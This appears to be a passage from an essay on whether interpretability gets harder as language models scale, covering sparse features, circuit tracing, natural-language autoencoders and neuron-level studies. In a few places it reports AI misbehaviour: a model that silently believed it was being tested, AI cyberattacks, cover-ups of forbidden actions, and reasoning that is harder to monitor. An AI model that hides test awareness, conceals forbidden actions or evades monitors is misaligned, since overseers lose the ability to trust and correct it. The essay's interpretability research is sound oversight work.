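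By the scaling law for web text given earlier, a model trained with a tenth of the compute of a 100-billion-parameter model has an average loss of about 2.07, only slightly higher than the larger model's 2.01. A small rise in average loss can still hide a lost skill, as it did when researchers removed layers. The substitution also affected only one point in GPT-4, and the original weights still computed everything else.

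The substitution takes more computation than running the original model. GPT-4's width is secret, but at GPT-3's width of 12,288, finding the active features among 16 million takes about 390 billion operations per token, more than GPT-3's entire forward pass. An ordinary model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute would have about a third of its parameters and take about a third of the arithmetic to run. It would predict text as well as the altered GPT-4, though it might not predict GPT-4's own output as well.

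A single feature's responses can sometimes be predicted with almost no computation. Gao and colleagues tested a method that predicts them by checking text for short word patterns, some with gaps that any word can fill. For one feature, 97% of the predicted responses were real, and the patterns caught 56% of all real responses. For another, the figures were 6% and 5%. They ran the full comparison on the small version of GPT-2, so the results don't show how the method fares on larger models.

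### Tracing one answer at a time

Features at one point in a network don't explain how it gets from a prompt to an answer. In 2025 Anthropic introduced circuit tracing to study those steps and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method approximates the feed-forward stages with features, then draws a graph of how the active features influence one another and the next token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that these graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

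That share is the researchers' own judgement, not a score for predictions on new prompts. It also comes mainly from one model, so it doesn't show a trend with size. Drawing a graph requires running the model on the prompt first, because the method uses the attention patterns from that run. Since the model has already produced its answer by then, the graph can save computation only if it reveals a rule that also holds for other prompts.

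*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a newer method that uses ordinary language instead of a fixed collection of features. The method trains one copy of the model being studied to turn that model's internal numbers into a written description, and a second copy to reconstruct the numbers from the description. The descriptions became more informative over training for all three models tested, including Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's larger models. They also revealed cases in which Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so.

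The copy that writes the description is as large as the original model, so a 100-token description of a single list of numbers takes about 100 passes. The compute needed for each description grows in proportion to the compute needed to run the model. This would be an absurd way to predict the next token, but a description could warn of behaviour that the model's written answer hides.

### Why some teams changed course

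Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described the field's aim as something like a precise MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. Two leading teams have since moved away from trying to explain everything. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. A year later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had also shifted from trying to fully decompose networks to work likely to help with safety within about 18 months.

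Lindsey's stated reasons for these changes include a growing need to investigate incidents, such as cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. A team can put such work first without concluding that large models are too complicated to explain completely.

Another of Lindsey's reasons is that reading a model's written reasoning, an easy way to predict what it will do next, may be getting less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither comparison isolates size, since the models also differ in training. Lindsey's team hopes to compensate by monitoring the numbers inside the model, which adds little computation if the monitor is simple, such as a linear probe.

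### Whether larger models are cleaner

Some researchers expect larger models to be harder to interpret, even after allowing for their extra abilities, because the explanations will be more technical. Others expect them to be easier to interpret. If superposition comes from a shortage of neurons, a larger model with the same abilities should have less of it, because there is room for each concept to have its own neuron.

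In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for why neurons seemed unreadable. Cammarata started the neuron-description project at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. The essay, which Cammarata calls a working hypothesis, revisits InceptionV1, an image-recognition network whose last layer had seemed unreadable. Changes to the architecture made 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret, while the network's size and training data stayed the same.

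Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them readable at every size. A small version might have a single neuron for all cars, while a larger one has separate neurons for particular kinds. On this account, a larger network has more neurons to describe but is no more confusing, and each description can be narrower.

In early checks of Qwen3-32B, a language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function in each direction, positive and negative. In the 2023 project, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. Better tools and looser criteria could explain much of this difference, because the result depends on how closely related two uses must be to count as one function. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

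*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) supports part of this argument. The study looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about the Gospels. In both cases it promotes the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

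#### Predicting neurons from better descriptions

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested how well such descriptions predict what neurons do. They had AI agents experiment on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, and write the descriptions. Given a description, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage. Replacing a neuron's strong responses with simulated ones repaired 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off that could be repaired.

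These results are much better than those of 2023 and show that AI can now do much of the work. The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds because the comparison was with random text, most of which has nothing to do with the neuron. Passages that almost fit the description would be a harder test. The study also covers only one model, so it cannot show whether descriptions get better or worse with size. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the leading AI companies knows whether the methods work on models with secret architectures.

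#### How many neurons need explaining

Tigges and colleagues also found that the loss rose by only 2.9% when, for each token, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neurons in the selected experts. If most active neurons barely matter, there is much less to explain. inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in loss when comparing 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. In all four families of models without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 per token.

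Relative to the compute needed to run the models, the result is more favourable to Goodfire than the title suggests. In every family, the number of neurons needed grew more slowly than the number of parameters. The last column shows how much the number of possible pairs of those neurons grew.

| Family | Growth in parameters | Growth in neurons needed | Growth in possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
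| Gemma 3, 270 million to 27 billion | 100-fold | 20.5-fold | 420-fold |
| Qwen3, 0.6 to 14 billion | 23-fold | 6.1-fold | 37-fold |
| OLMo, 1 to 7 billion | 7-fold | 2.3-fold | 5-fold |
| Granite, 2 to 8 billion | 4-fold | 1.4-fold | 2-fold |

If each neuron takes a fixed amount of work to describe, the total work grows more slowly than the computation needed to run the model, so larger models are easier to describe relative to their computation. If an explanation has to cover how the neurons affect one another, the work could grow faster than that computation, as the Gemma and Qwen figures suggest. The true growth should be lower than in the last column, because most pairs of neurons probably have no important connection. But the important connections still have to be found, and finding the smallest circuit is NP-hard in the worst case.

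Even the slower growth leaves too much for people to check by hand. At one minute per neuron, checking the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for one token would take more than two years of full-time work. The smallest model's 14,000 would take about six weeks. Automated descriptions remove most of that labour, and each description can be reused whenever its neuron is active. By comparison, a computer needs only about 54 billion operations to run the largest model on the same token.
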